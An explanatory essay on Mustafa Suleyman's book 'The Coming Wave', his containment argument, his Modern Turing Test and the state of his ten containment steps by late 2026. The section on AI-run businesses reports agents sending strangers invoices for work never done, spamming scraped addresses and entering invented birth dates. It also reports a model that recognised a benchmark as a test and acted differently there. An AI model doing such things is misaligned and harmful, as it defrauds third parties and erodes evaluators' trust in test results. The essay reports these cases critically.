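# From "The Coming Wave" to humanist superintelligence: how Mustafa Suleyman's 2023 book shaped his 2025 programme at Microsoft

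## The book's argument: why containment looks impossible and why people avoid the subject

*The Coming Wave* is a 2023 book by the British AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, written with the publisher and author Michael Bhaskar. It is about artificial intelligence and synthetic biology (the design of new organisms and the redesign of existing ones), and what may happen once both are cheap enough for almost anyone to use. Suleyman thinks societies must find a way to contain these technologies, even though he thinks history suggests they can't. In November 2025, as head of Microsoft AI, he announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence". He again made containment a central term, but used it in a narrower sense.

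Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human performance at all tasks. Alignment means making an AI system's aims fit human interests, whereas containment is the ability to restrain a system or technology whatever its aims.

### Where the book came from

Suleyman dropped out of Oxford to help set up a telephone counselling service, the Muslim Youth Helpline. He also worked for the Mayor of London on human rights. In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg to reproduce human intelligence in software. Google bought the company in 2014. Suleyman moved to a policy job at Google's parent company in 2019 and left in 2022 to start Inflection AI, which made a supportive chatbot, Pi. He was still running Inflection when the book came out, and he took over Microsoft AI in March 2024.

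Suleyman was already working in the AI industry when he wrote the book, before he joined Microsoft. In an interview the month it was published, Rob Wiblin, head of research at the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, pointed out that Suleyman wanted to buy time while also building one of the largest supercomputers in the world. Suleyman replied that the incentives to build large AI models were overwhelming and that his staying out wouldn't make them any less likely.

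Michael Bhaskar co-founded the publishing company Canelo and had already written *Human Frontiers*, about the future of big ideas. Between 2017 and 2019 he was a consultant writer in residence at DeepMind. The title page reads "Mustafa Suleyman with Michael Bhaskar" and the two share the copyright, but Suleyman narrates in the first person, the anecdotes are his, and reviewers generally attribute the argument to him.

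Suleyman covers AI and biology in one book because, he argues, nearly everything in the human world comes either from living things or from human intelligence, and people are learning to engineer both at once. He treats robotics and quantum computing as supporting technologies. AI gets most of the attention, which annoyed at least one reviewer, but the most frightening example in the opening chapter is biological.

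### From cheap tools to the dilemma

The argument starts from what Suleyman calls a seemingly immutable law: almost every foundational technology gets cheaper and easier to use, and then it spreads. *Containment for AI* (Suleyman, 2024), an essay that restates the book's case, gives examples. Europe had one printing press in the 1440s, Gutenberg's in Mainz, and around 1,000 fifty years later. Carl Benz had sold 69 cars eight years after he invented his automobile in 1885; a little over a century later there were more than two billion internal combustion engines. The book uses "wave" to mean the worldwide spread of a generation of technology built around something with very general uses, such as electricity.

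As a technology spreads, its makers lose control of what it does. In a passage the publisher reprinted as *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave* (2025), Suleyman recalls that Edison meant the phonograph for recording people's thoughts and helping the blind, and was horrified that most buyers wanted music. Fridge makers did not intend to damage the ozone layer with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Suleyman calls such harms "revenge effects", a term that probably comes from Edward Tenner's *Why Things Bite Back*, which appears in The Coming Wave's *Select bibliography*.

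In their glossary, Suleyman and Bhaskar define the containment problem as technology's "predisposition to diffuse widely in waves" and its tendency to have effects, some of them harmful, that nobody can foresee or control. They define containment as "the ability to monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies".

AI safety researchers often use "containment" to mean keeping a single AI system inside a secure computer. Suleyman uses it much more broadly, for the control of whole technologies. In the reprinted passage he includes the power to stop a technology from proliferating in the first place. In *Containment for AI* he says the task is not to put AI in a sealed box, except in cases like rogue malware and engineered pathogens, and he counts treaties, company culture and public pressure among the means. Even a perfectly obedient AI model would not solve the problem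 of proliferation if anyone could download it and ask for help with a virus. He told Wiblin much the same, that the main threat to the nation-state was the proliferation of power and that the existence of the models was secondary.

Every technology poses the containment problem to some degree, but Suleyman thinks four features make it worse for the coming wave. Unless another source is cited, the examples here are from *The Coming Wave*, as reported in SuperSummary's study guide.

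- Asymmetry: a small actor can do damage out of all proportion to its resources. In 2022 a scratch group of Ukrainian engineers, drone hobbyists and soldiers fixed small explosives to drones, destroyed vehicles and a supply base, and forced Russian troops to retreat.
- Hyper-evolution: the technology improves faster than institutions can respond. In their own short summary of the book for the Next Big Idea Club, Bhaskar and Suleyman point to AI models that went from hundreds of millions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to trillions in a few years.
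- Omni-use: one system serves a huge range of purposes, so it ends up everywhere. DeepMind's Gato could already perform about 600 different tasks.
- Autonomy: systems act without a human approving each step. Engineers set an AI system's objective, but the system finds its own strategy, often by a process they can't explain.

Hyper-evolution, the rapid pace at which the technology develops, is a major reason containment looks impossible. In *The AI power paradox*, Suleyman and the political scientist Ian Bremmer argued that the speed of change is a policy problem of its own, because each problem gets harder while officials are still working on it.

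Suleyman also argues that developers will not stop voluntarily. In 2017 AlphaGo, a program built by his own company, DeepMind, beat Ke Jie, the world's top Go player, in Wuzhen. Suleyman calls this China's "Sputnik moment" because the Chinese government soon announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. His company therefore helped to start the race he worries about. Each government assumes that its rivals are racing and so joins in, which makes the assumption true. Researchers want to publish, so code, data and papers circulate freely. There is also a financial incentive, and Suleyman cites a forecast that AI will add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. Other motives he lists are the wish to solve problems like climate change and the ego of scientists, which he thinks people underrate.

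Suleyman regards the state as the main agent of containment because it can license, police and sign treaties. Citizens grant it a monopoly on force and expect order and public services in return. He argues that the wave weakens states just when they are needed to contain it. New forms of violence, misinformation, lost jobs and accidents strain the bargain with citizens, while power moves up to giant companies and authoritarian governments and down to small groups that can live outside the usual structures.

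Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), who reviewed *The Coming Wave* for the American military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, fully accept the containment problem but object to this step. They argue that if almost anyone can eventually use Chinese or American advances, no single state can contain them, and real containment would require states to give up some sovereignty. The objection isn't quite fair to Suleyman, who includes treaties among his ten steps. But it does identify a weakness in his argument, because the rivalry that drives the wave is largely between states, and he asks those same states to restrain it.

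He calls the result the dilemma. If powerful tools spread freely, somebody will eventually cause a catastrophe, by design or by accident. If governments try to prevent that with enough surveillance to catch everyone, they build a dystopia. Giving up the technologies wouldn't work either, because societies need them for medicine, food and energy, and because, Suleyman says, technologically stagnant societies tend to collapse. The narrow path is a balance of openness and closure that avoids both outcomes, and he thinks it gets narrower as the tools get cheaper. The phrase probably comes from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's *The Narrow Corridor*, another title in the bibliography, which argues that liberty survives only where state and society keep each other in check. Suleyman used their term "shackled Leviathan" when he talked to Wiblin.

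### Pessimism aversion

Suleyman argues that few people in the industry talk about containing a danger he considers so large because of pessimism aversion. The book's glossary describes this as a kind of optimism bias in which people, especially elites, ignore, play down or reject accounts of the future that they find too negative. He supports the argument with two scenes from his own life.

A few years after founding DeepMind, Suleyman showed a slide deck to about a dozen technology founders and chief executives in a boardroom on the American West Coast. He warned of invasions of privacy, misinformation and cyberweapons. He also argued that AI would do to routine mental work what machines had done to manual work, making first tasks, then whole jobs, then most of the workers in a sector unnecessary. The last slide was a still from *The Simpsons* in which the townspeople advance with clubs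 and torches. "The pitchforks are coming," he said, meaning for the people at the table. They stared at him, then asked why no economic indicator showed any of this, and told him that AI would create new demand and therefore new jobs.

The other scene took place at a university seminar on technology risks, shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic. A professor with more than two decades of experience showed how fast the price of DNA synthesisers was falling. Someone with graduate-level training could set one up in a garage for a few tens of thousands of dollars, and might soon make a pathogen more lethal and more transmissible than anything in nature. The professor said that one person probably already "has the capacity to kill a billion people". The audience squirmed and coughed. People objected that such diseases must be hard to make, or that someone could surely lock down the databases or secure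 the hardware. Suleyman was shaken but kept quiet. Everyone then went to dinner and chatted as usual, including him. This scene is more convincing than the first, mostly because Suleyman admits that he avoided the subject too.

In 2023, Wiblin asked Suleyman which arguments made sceptics pay attention. Suleyman said that, in his experience, talking about misuse worked, above all with national security officials, whom he found much more sober. Talk of superintelligence had failed, and he thought it had distracted policymakers for years. He said he had felt like "the weirdo in the corner" for his whole career, and that people in Silicon Valley sometimes called him a "decel", short for decelerationist. He rejected the choice between optimist and pessimist, saying that he was describing facts as he saw them and that people should "rip it apart" if he was wrong.

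The bias may well be real, but the opening chapter's evidence for it is Suleyman's recollection of two occasions, involving people he doesn't name. Some of what he describes was argument rather than avoidance. "The indicators don't show it" was quite a good reason at the time, and the objections at the seminar were claims that someone could have checked.

A worse problem is that the chapter moves straight from critics' objections to pessimism aversion, an emotional refusal common among the secure and powerful. Suleyman lists the objections: that change is incremental, that this is another hype cycle, that institutions cope better than he thinks, and that past prophets of doom were wrong. Pessimism aversion might explain why somebody holds these views, but it doesn't show that they are mistaken. Suleyman recognises this distinction in his own case. He admitted to Wiblin that his case against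 open-sourcing future models was "a bit of a total conflict of interest", since he ran a well-funded rival, but he still believed he was right and hoped that other people would make the argument too. The founders in the boardroom could also be right despite their interests.

"Pessimism aversion" is more than a put-down only if evidence could count against it. The idea would be weaker if technology leaders were just as dismissive of cheerful forecasts with equally thin support, or if people with no stake in the industry dismissed the same warnings at the same rate. It would be weaker still if the dismissers' predictions proved more accurate than the alarmed ones, because the "aversion" would then just be good judgment. By Suleyman's own account, national security officials don't suffer from it, which fits the idea poorly because they are as elite as anyone.

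Suleyman himself told Wiblin that he saw no sign of a runaway intelligence explosion, in which an AI system rapidly improves itself beyond human control, and that picturing a model that deceives its makers and escapes was anthropomorphism and a distraction. Read literally, the glossary's definition of pessimism aversion covers this, because he was playing down a very negative story. He had reasons, and he still gave a nontrivial chance to some existential threat within a decade. But other people who play down such stories may have reasons too, and the label ignores them. In *AI's Wave*, a 2024 review in Issues in Science and Technology, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs doubt that any body could detect and prevent dangerous AI development worldwide, and they wonder whether Suleyman, with his hopes for global rules, is averse to pessimism himself. The concept is useful for checking one's own reasoning,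 but it doesn't show that an opponent is wrong.

### Has anyone ever contained a technology?

The opening chapter is titled "Containment is not possible", and Suleyman supports the claim with historical examples. P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment*, a wiki page that paraphrases the book, says that rulers and guilds tried to hold back the printing press, the crossbow and the flying shuttle, and that Tokugawa Japan and the Qianlong emperor's China resisted foreign technology in general. None of these efforts worked in the long run. Nuclear weapons are the great exception, which Suleyman concedes grudgingly. In *Containment for AI* he grants that countries have used them only in 1945 and that arsenals are far below their 1980s peak, but he also points to the thousands of warheads still deployed, the Cuban missile crisis, and the nuclear material that disappeared from a US government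 employee's car in 2017. He calls nuclear weapons "a very partial and uneasy exception".

A reviewer for the Raspberry Pi magazine called the examples cherry-picked and was surprised that nuclear weapons were the only containment success. The complaint has some merit, because a "foundational" technology almost has to be one that spread. Any technology that a government suppressed early would never make the list, so the immutable law is partly true by definition. Suleyman lists CFCs among his revenge effects but oddly omits them from the successes, even though governments went on to phase them out under the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

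In Japan, the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1600 to 1868, all but eliminated gun manufacture, according to lupusyonderboy's newsletter *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*. That success lasted for generations, so it counts as a failure only if containment has to be permanent. A government that kept dangerous AI in check for even a fraction of that time would have good reason to be pleased. The case also weakens the claim that stagnant societies collapse, since Edo grew under the Tokugawa from a fishing village into a city of a million people, according to *Qing*, a University of Texas course page. The shoguns' methods, however, support Suleyman, because they relied on the authoritarian control that forms one half of his dilemma. The shoguns took hostages, limited fortifications and placed loyalists among the regional lords until no rival power remained, which removed the competition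 that he blames for the spread of technology.

Such cases refute the chapter title's "not possible", taken strictly, but they only qualify Suleyman's actual view, since his law covers "almost" every technology and he ends the chapter by saying that containment is not possible "on the face of it". The bigger difficulty is that he uses "containment" both for keeping a technology scarce, as governments have tried to do with the bomb, and for making a common technology safe. In Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, a 2023 interview, he named today's "unbelievably safe" aircraft as a successful case of containment, thanks to strict licensing. Aircraft are everywhere, so governments achieved only the second kind. The record on keeping technologies scarce is poor, but the record on making common ones safe is fairly good, and he notes in the opening chapter that fewer planes crash and cars are cleaner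 than they were. The glossary's definition of containment includes monitoring and curtailing, so it easily covers licensed aircraft, and by that standard containment is common.

Suleyman's best reply is that neither precedent applies to the new wave. He and Bhaskar point out that it takes a state or a very rich company to build a nuclear plant or an aircraft carrier, while the wave's leading technologies are becoming radically cheaper by the month. This is a decent argument, but it rests on the four features and no longer on the history of technology since the hand axe. It also isn't conclusive, since Suleyman told Axios that humans could keep control of AI because it runs on physical chips and cables.

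The bluntest dissent is in Air University's review of *The Coming Wave*, by Brad Worley, a captain in the US Air Force. Worley thinks the book overstates the threat from AI and synthetic biology, dwells on worst cases such as total surveillance and corporations on the scale of the East India Company, and then offers remedies that Suleyman himself admits are close to impossible. He argues that it leaves out how societies gradually adapt to a technology as it arrives, so the outcome may fall well short of the extremes. His point about tone is fair. But he gives no estimate of the threat himself, and Suleyman already concedes that each catastrophe may be unlikely and rests his case on how bad it would be. They differ over whether societies would have time to adapt, and the printing press is not much of a guide to that because it took fifty years to spread from one press to a thousand.

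## Artificial capable intelligence and the Modern Turing Test

How long societies have to adapt depends partly on when AI systems can act in the world with little help, which Suleyman thought would be soon. He called such systems artificial capable intelligence (ACI). In their glossary, Suleyman and Bhaskar define AI as the science of teaching machines to learn humanlike capabilities, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the point at which an AI performs all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. ACI falls between the two. It can handle many kinds of complicated work but remains far from fully general. Because the bar for AGI is so high, ACI covers a wide range of systems.

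Suleyman wanted the category because he thought the debate in 2023 missed what mattered. *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (Suleyman, 2023) says that people talked either about the AI already in their phones, cars and ChatGPT, or about a speculative AGI or superintelligence due at "some hazy point in the future". He expected something in between to arrive first and to transform the economy long before AGI. He argued that most of the world's economic output passes through screens that an AI could use, so an ACI inside a company could sell, hire, lobby and plan while a small team of managers checked its work. The same abilities would help someone win an election or take over a rival's computer systems. ACI is a practical application of autonomy, one of the four features described in the book, and he thought serious job losses would start with it.

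### The instruction

In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a judge holds a typed conversation and guesses whether the other party is a person or a machine. Suleyman thought language models had arguably passed it already, and that passing it was a poor guide to how they would affect society. His replacement, the Modern Turing Test, measures what a machine can get done rather than whether it is intelligent. To pass, an AI must act successfully on the instruction "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months", starting with an investment of $100,000.

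The AI would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers and logistics hubs, negotiate contracts, and create and run marketing campaigns. A business plan and some advertising copy would not be enough, since GPT-4 could already write those. A human could approve various points, open a bank account and sign the documents, but the AI would have to do everything else.

Suleyman said that something like this "could be as little as two years away", which meant July 2025 at the earliest. He said developers still had to improve hierarchical planning, the ability to combine many goals and subgoals into one continuous process. They also had to add a reliable memory and access to accurate, current databases of things like components. He thought there should be a conversation, "and, likely, a pause", before anyone ran such a system live.

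### What would a pass prove?

The test has serious problems as a measurement. The instruction is unclear about whether the $1 million is sales or profit. An AI that bought $100,000 of stock, sold it at cost and repeated this ten times would have $1 million in sales and no profit. Suleyman's later phrase, "turn it into $1 million", suggests he means the money left at the end.

One success on the Modern Turing Test would prove little. A gambler who staked $100,000 on a fair bet at nine to one would finish with $1 million one time in ten. An agent that ordered a warehouse full of a single fashionable gadget would be making a similar bet, and if enough companies ran enough agents, some would succeed by luck. A convincing pass would need repeated runs, preferably alongside people with the same money and deadline.

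Failure is even harder to interpret, because nearly everyone would fail. Hackaday, a website for hardware hobbyists, made this point when the proposal appeared, adding that founders who have made a million often start another company that fails. It also suggested that a simple script for picking mutual funds could pass, given enough time. That objection doesn't apply to the 2023 wording, which specifies a retail platform and a few months. At 7% a year, a fund would take about 34 years to grow tenfold.

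One of Hackaday's readers raised a better objection, that if an easy tenfold return existed, one of the people involved would steal it. Profit depends on what competitors do as well as on skill. Suleyman expected nearly everyone to have access to ACI eventually, but if thousands of equally good agents were pursuing the same opportunities, few of them could multiply their money by ten. The test might therefore get harder to pass as the technology it is meant to detect becomes common.

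Starting capital matters too. An agent with $100,000 can buy advertising, order in bulk and survive a bad month, which most new shopkeepers can't.

A test that scores agents on the money they make can reward fraud. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs, a company that tests AI agents, reported giving seven leading models $300 and an unlocked computer each and telling them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It then sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and spammed them. The seven businesses had no revenue, and Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices at once. But if a few recipients had paid, the fraud would have improved Qwen's score.

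Suleyman has since closed part of this gap. *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) quotes him as asking in January 2026 whether an agent could take $100,000 and "legally turn it into $1 million". Adding "legally" rules out fake invoices, but still allows legal ways of making money at other people's expense. The quoted sentence also omits the retail platform and the time limit, so an agent could again pass by holding a mutual fund for long enough.

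Gizmodo mocked the test for treating the ability to make money as intelligence. This is a little unfair, since Suleyman had said he wasn't testing for intelligence as such. The best defence of his test is that it measures what an AI does rather than what it says. The agent has to deal with unreliable suppliers and customers who want refunds, and a fluent product description isn't enough to make a sale. A Hackaday reader who doubted that the test could work still thought it better than Turing's, because it at least began to involve the real world.

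Suleyman also offered the Modern Turing Test as a warning that AI had entered a new phase, but the bar is probably too high for that purpose. Employers will not wait for an agent that can multiply money by ten. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has pointed out that an AI manager only has to compete with human performance at a lower cost in some cases. Most competent people couldn't pass the test, so AI might start replacing workers long before it could pass.

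### Businesses run by AI

In early 2025 Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, while Andon's staff filled the shelves and secretly posed as the wholesaler. The shop lost money. Claudius passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru that cost $15 online, sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, and for a while told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It also gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, although they made up about 99% of its customers. Anthropic made the experiment public in June 2025, the month before the earliest date Suleyman had given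 for an AI to pass the Modern Turing Test.

The second phase went much better. Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, ran shops in San Francisco, New York and London. Anthropic's second report, *Project Vend* (2025), shows that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Claudius now had a customer database and a web browser, and could always see what each item had cost. Checklists helped a lot, as Anthropic's instructions made Claudius research prices and delivery times before quoting them. An AI "chief executive" helped much less, because it approved Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

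People still had to make the deliveries and get the agents out of trouble. Claudius and its boss were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. So an agent can fail the "legally" requirement without trying to cheat. When the Wall Street Journal's newsroom hosted the shop, journalists talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, as PYMNTS recounts in *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

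AI looks far more capable in simulated shops. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, haggles by email, pays $2 a day for the site, and deals with late deliveries and dishonest wholesalers. Its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that by mid-November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached $16,484.21, about 33 times its starting money, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached $15,514.70.

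These returns are far above the tenfold that Suleyman asks for, but $500 is much less than a busy vending machine can take in a year, and nobody could invest $100,000 in one machine and earn the same rate of return. Another weakness of the simulation is that a model can recognise it as a test, as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did. It wrote that it remembered the benchmark's paper, and it treated failing suppliers and complaining customers as possible traps. It placed small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods. It came only 12th, with $9,628.48, though Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the poor score. Still, an agent that is guessing what the examiner wants isn't quite running a business, which is a good argument for Suleyman's insistence on testing in the real world.

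The closest experiment to his test is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, released on 5 December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. Each business had a bank account, a debit card, card payments, web hosting and email. As Faisal (2026) explains in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, the agents had to think up something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot, deliver it within 24 hours and give refunds easily. Andon Labs banned unsolicited sales messages and human help, but Astra asked for help 21 times.

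All fifteen businesses lost money. Together they made 12 sales worth $825.91 and lost $2,742, before the cost of running the models.

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first because it barely traded. It spent about $65 per business on advertising and turned customers away, and a model that did nothing would have beaten it. Fable, which had been cautious in the simulation, did nearly all the selling here, but its advertising cost more than it earned. Its same-day funeral programmes brought in $338 from two sales but lost $503, the worst result of the fifteen. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on its adverts bought something, against roughly 4% for a typical business run by people. Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, which Fable refused to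 do.

There is no good evidence that any AI has passed the Modern Turing Test. Metatrends' *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously*, a newsletter article based on an interview with Suleyman, asserts that the test "is already being passed", but agents that can't make a profit on $1,000 are far from turning $100,000 into $1 million. The trials don't show that a pass is impossible, either. Three days in the run-up to Christmas is a very short time to run a company, and Andon Labs thinks the models are getting close to running a profitable one. A larger trial may follow. In July 2026 the start-up Skyfall AI said it would buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and let its AI run much of it, as Gil (2026) reported in *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*. That would be closer to Suleyman's sums, but the AI would begin with a product and paying customers, which the other agents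 have found hardest to get.

Suleyman's list of missing abilities was partly right. Memory was a problem in the first Project Vend, and better record-keeping was among the changes that came before the improvement. But gaps in planning and memory don't explain why an agent gives away a PlayStation or bills strangers for nothing. In an earlier Bottleneck Labs trial, *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the agent made useful changes to the code of a live phone app, then spent most of its 24 hours trying and failing to find a way to reach customers. It gained five users and no revenue. Suleyman had advised pausing first, but nobody did. These experiments were small, but the people who received Qwen's invoices had not agreed to take part.

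### The three-year forecast

In the opening chapter of *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman wrote more broadly that AI looked set to reach human-level performance across a very wide range of tasks within three years. Three years from publication is September 2026.

Whether Suleyman was right depends on what counts as a task. He has a good case if it means a self-contained piece of work, such as writing a program or drafting a contract. The Make Me a Million agents built websites, bought advertising and took payments within days, which arguably meets the glossary's definition of ACI, even though they would fail the test he designed to detect it. His case is weaker if a task means work that an employer would accept from a member of staff. In late 2026 the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports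 that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Suleyman's later forecasts suggest that he doesn't think the moment has arrived. In February 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that within a year or 18 months AI would fully automate most tasks that involve sitting at a computer. *No, you can't make Claude or ChatGPT 'suffer'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that on 7 December he said models would probably overtake people in 2027, and "certainly by '28", at many or even most of the tasks that knowledge workers do on a computer. Lichtenberg rightly calls this slightly looser than the February forecast. It also covers only digital work, whereas the book spoke of a very wide range of tasks. By his own reckoning, then, the 2023 forecast was probably only one or two years too early.

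## The ten steps toward containment and what became of them

Even if Suleyman's forecast was a year or two early, it left governments little time to prepare. He sets out his plan for using that time in "Ten Steps Toward Containment", the last numbered chapter of *The Coming Wave*. Suleyman and Bhaskar describe the steps as a "hard, nested set of constraints" that starts with code and DNA and ends with international treaties.

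### How the plan fits together

Suleyman compares the steps to concentric circles and to the layers of an onion. The innermost circle contains the few people who write AI code or handle DNA, and each circle further out includes more people, until the ninth includes the general public. He warns that "each alone is insufficient". For example, an off switch is little use unless someone checks that it works and can stop a company that fails the check from carrying on.

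In the chapter before the ten steps, Suleyman calls them marginal gains and "necessary groundwork" that might give containment a chance, and admits that they might fail.

The plan draws on the work of Kevin Esvelt, a biotechnologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who also endorsed the book. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), Esvelt expected that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would be able to get the information needed to start a pandemic single-handedly. He proposed to delay them with a treaty against research that identifies pandemic-capable viruses and with screening of all orders for synthetic DNA. He thought the screening could cut unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. Governments would set up genetic sequencing to detect any spreading pathogen. They would defend their populations with comfortable respirators for essential workers and germicidal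 lights that can remove over 90% of airborne and surface pathogens in seconds.

Delay has a clear purpose in Esvelt's plan because he specifies what governments should build in the meantime. Once the people who run the water and power supplies have good respirators, a published virus genome is much less dangerous. Suleyman borrows the idea of delay and also wants DNA screening, but he has no obvious equivalent of the respirator for AI. His plans for the extra time are much vaguer: pass laws, form alliances, build better defensive technologies and work out further containment strategies.

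### The steps, from the inside out

The first step, technical safety, is for AI developers, biologists and their funders. Suleyman wants "an Apollo program on AI safety and biosafety", and a law requiring leading companies to spend a fixed share of their research budgets, perhaps 20%, on safety. The hardest task is to build a "bulletproof off switch". He concedes that nobody yet knows how to do this for technologies that are widely distributed and might resist being switched off.

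Shapiro (2023), in *The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman review*, complained that Suleyman doesn't explain why companies would divert money from rushing products to market. A legal requirement would be reason enough. The harder problem is deciding what counts as safety research, because companies would want a broad definition. The 20% figure was not extreme. A month after the book came out, leading researchers, including three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, asked companies and governments for at least a third, as Insurance Journal (2023) reported. By December 2026 no government had imposed either figure or paid for anything on the scale of Apollo.

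The second step is audits, because a safety measure is worth little if outsiders can't verify it. Suleyman suggests tracking the data used to train models, keeping records of harmful incidents, and making AI companies check who their customers are, as banks do. In 2023 his company Inflection signed voluntary commitments at the White House. He told Wiblin that some of these should become law, starting with a requirement that each company disclose the size of its latest model.

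The commitments stayed voluntary for some time. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish protocols for testing their models for severe risks, and four more joined later. Twelve had published one by the time the evaluation organisation METR compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The European Union then went further. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026), the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are close to what Suleyman asked for, though only within one large market.

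The third step is for governments to buy time by using the choke points in the supply chains they partly control. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML supplies the machines TSMC needs. Six companies dominate large-scale cloud computing. Suleyman's main example is the US export controls on advanced chips, imposed on 7 October 2022, which he describes as a declaration of war on China.

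Those controls had a large gap, because Chinese companies could use Nvidia chips in data centres abroad without importing them. Since 19 November 2026 the US has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). So choke points exist, and governments are willing to use them. But the US is mainly trying to stay ahead of a rival, whereas Suleyman wanted time for safety work. He told Axios that governments could take the same approach at home to limit who develops the most powerful AI, but the US has not placed comparable limits on its own companies.

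A proposal from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, is closer to what Suleyman had in mind than an export ban is, because it includes a plan for using the time gained. It would set thresholds for the kinds of automated AI research that seem likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move staff and computing power into new applications, safety work or making society more resilient.

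In the fourth step Suleyman tells critics to become makers. He thinks too many of them write "theoretical oversight frameworks or op-eds calling for regulation" (quoted in Mitcham and Fuchs's review), and he wants them inside companies, where they can change what gets built. Mitcham and Fuchs observe that he presents himself as the model. This is awkward, because a critic who joins a company also acquires a salary, shares and a reason to believe that the work should continue. In his interview with Wiblin, Suleyman argued that makers get a say in decisions, and that people who worry about AI have to build a safe version to prove that it can exist. That is a good argument for having some critics inside companies, but it doesn't show that all credible critics must be practitioners. Air accident investigators, for example, are expected to be independent of the manufacturer.

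The fifth step asks founders to combine profit with social purpose. Suleyman admits that this is "incredibly hard", since shareholder capitalism has the great advantage of being simple. In 2023 he told Axios that he and his peers had "all set up public benefit corporations", a legal form in which directors must consider the public interest as well as profit. His was Inflection, which he left six months after the book came out to join Microsoft, an ordinary shareholder-owned company. His move doesn't refute the idea, but it does little to support it.

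Governments have the most to do. In the sixth step, Suleyman wants them to build technology instead of buying all of it, hire their own experts, and monitor new developments. Only "responsible certified developers" would be allowed to make the most sophisticated AI systems, DNA synthesisers and quantum computers. He would also move taxes from labour to capital, noting that the US taxes labour at an average of 25% and equipment and software at only 5%. Companies might pay the public a dividend worth a fixed portion of their value.

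Little of this has happened. Neither the US nor the EU requires a licence to build a frontier AI model. The European Commission can restrict an existing model, but a licensing system would require developers to get permission before building one. The US also has not shifted its taxes in the way he proposed.

Suleyman also wanted to keep AI out of election campaigns. Shapiro objected that a ban on AI in political advertisements would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Private companies, however, may forbid electioneering in their terms of service, and Suleyman suggested to Wiblin that large providers could do this. But he accepted that people would still use models they could download.

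The seventh step is alliances. "There is no path to technological safety without working with your adversaries", Suleyman writes, and he wants a treaty comparable to the ones on nuclear weapons. He would begin with an AI Audit Authority, an international body that would inspect AI systems without building or directly regulating them. Shapiro complains that he doesn't say how anyone would enforce a treaty against proliferation. The book's only hint is an alarming passage, quoted by P2P Foundation, in which Suleyman says that limiting proliferation means "real censorship, possibly well beyond national borders", and that people may see this, perhaps rightly, as American hegemony.

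The nearest thing to such an agreement is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, France and Canada among them, signed it on 9 November 2026 with ten companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. As The Next Web reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), the signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and share alerts about serious incidents, but agreed no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and Meta didn't sign, and neither did the US and China, the two leading AI powers. Without those two countries, the agreement falls far short of the nuclear treaties, and no international body yet has the power to audit AI companies.

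The eighth step is a change of culture among researchers and companies. Suleyman complains that the technology industry celebrates failure when a product doesn't sell, but not when a company breaches somebody's privacy. His model is aviation, where airlines and manufacturers learn from each other's accidents. He thinks a company that discovers a risk should first find a safe way to tell the rest of the world. He also wants scientists to take something like the Hippocratic oath and to pause before they build or publish.

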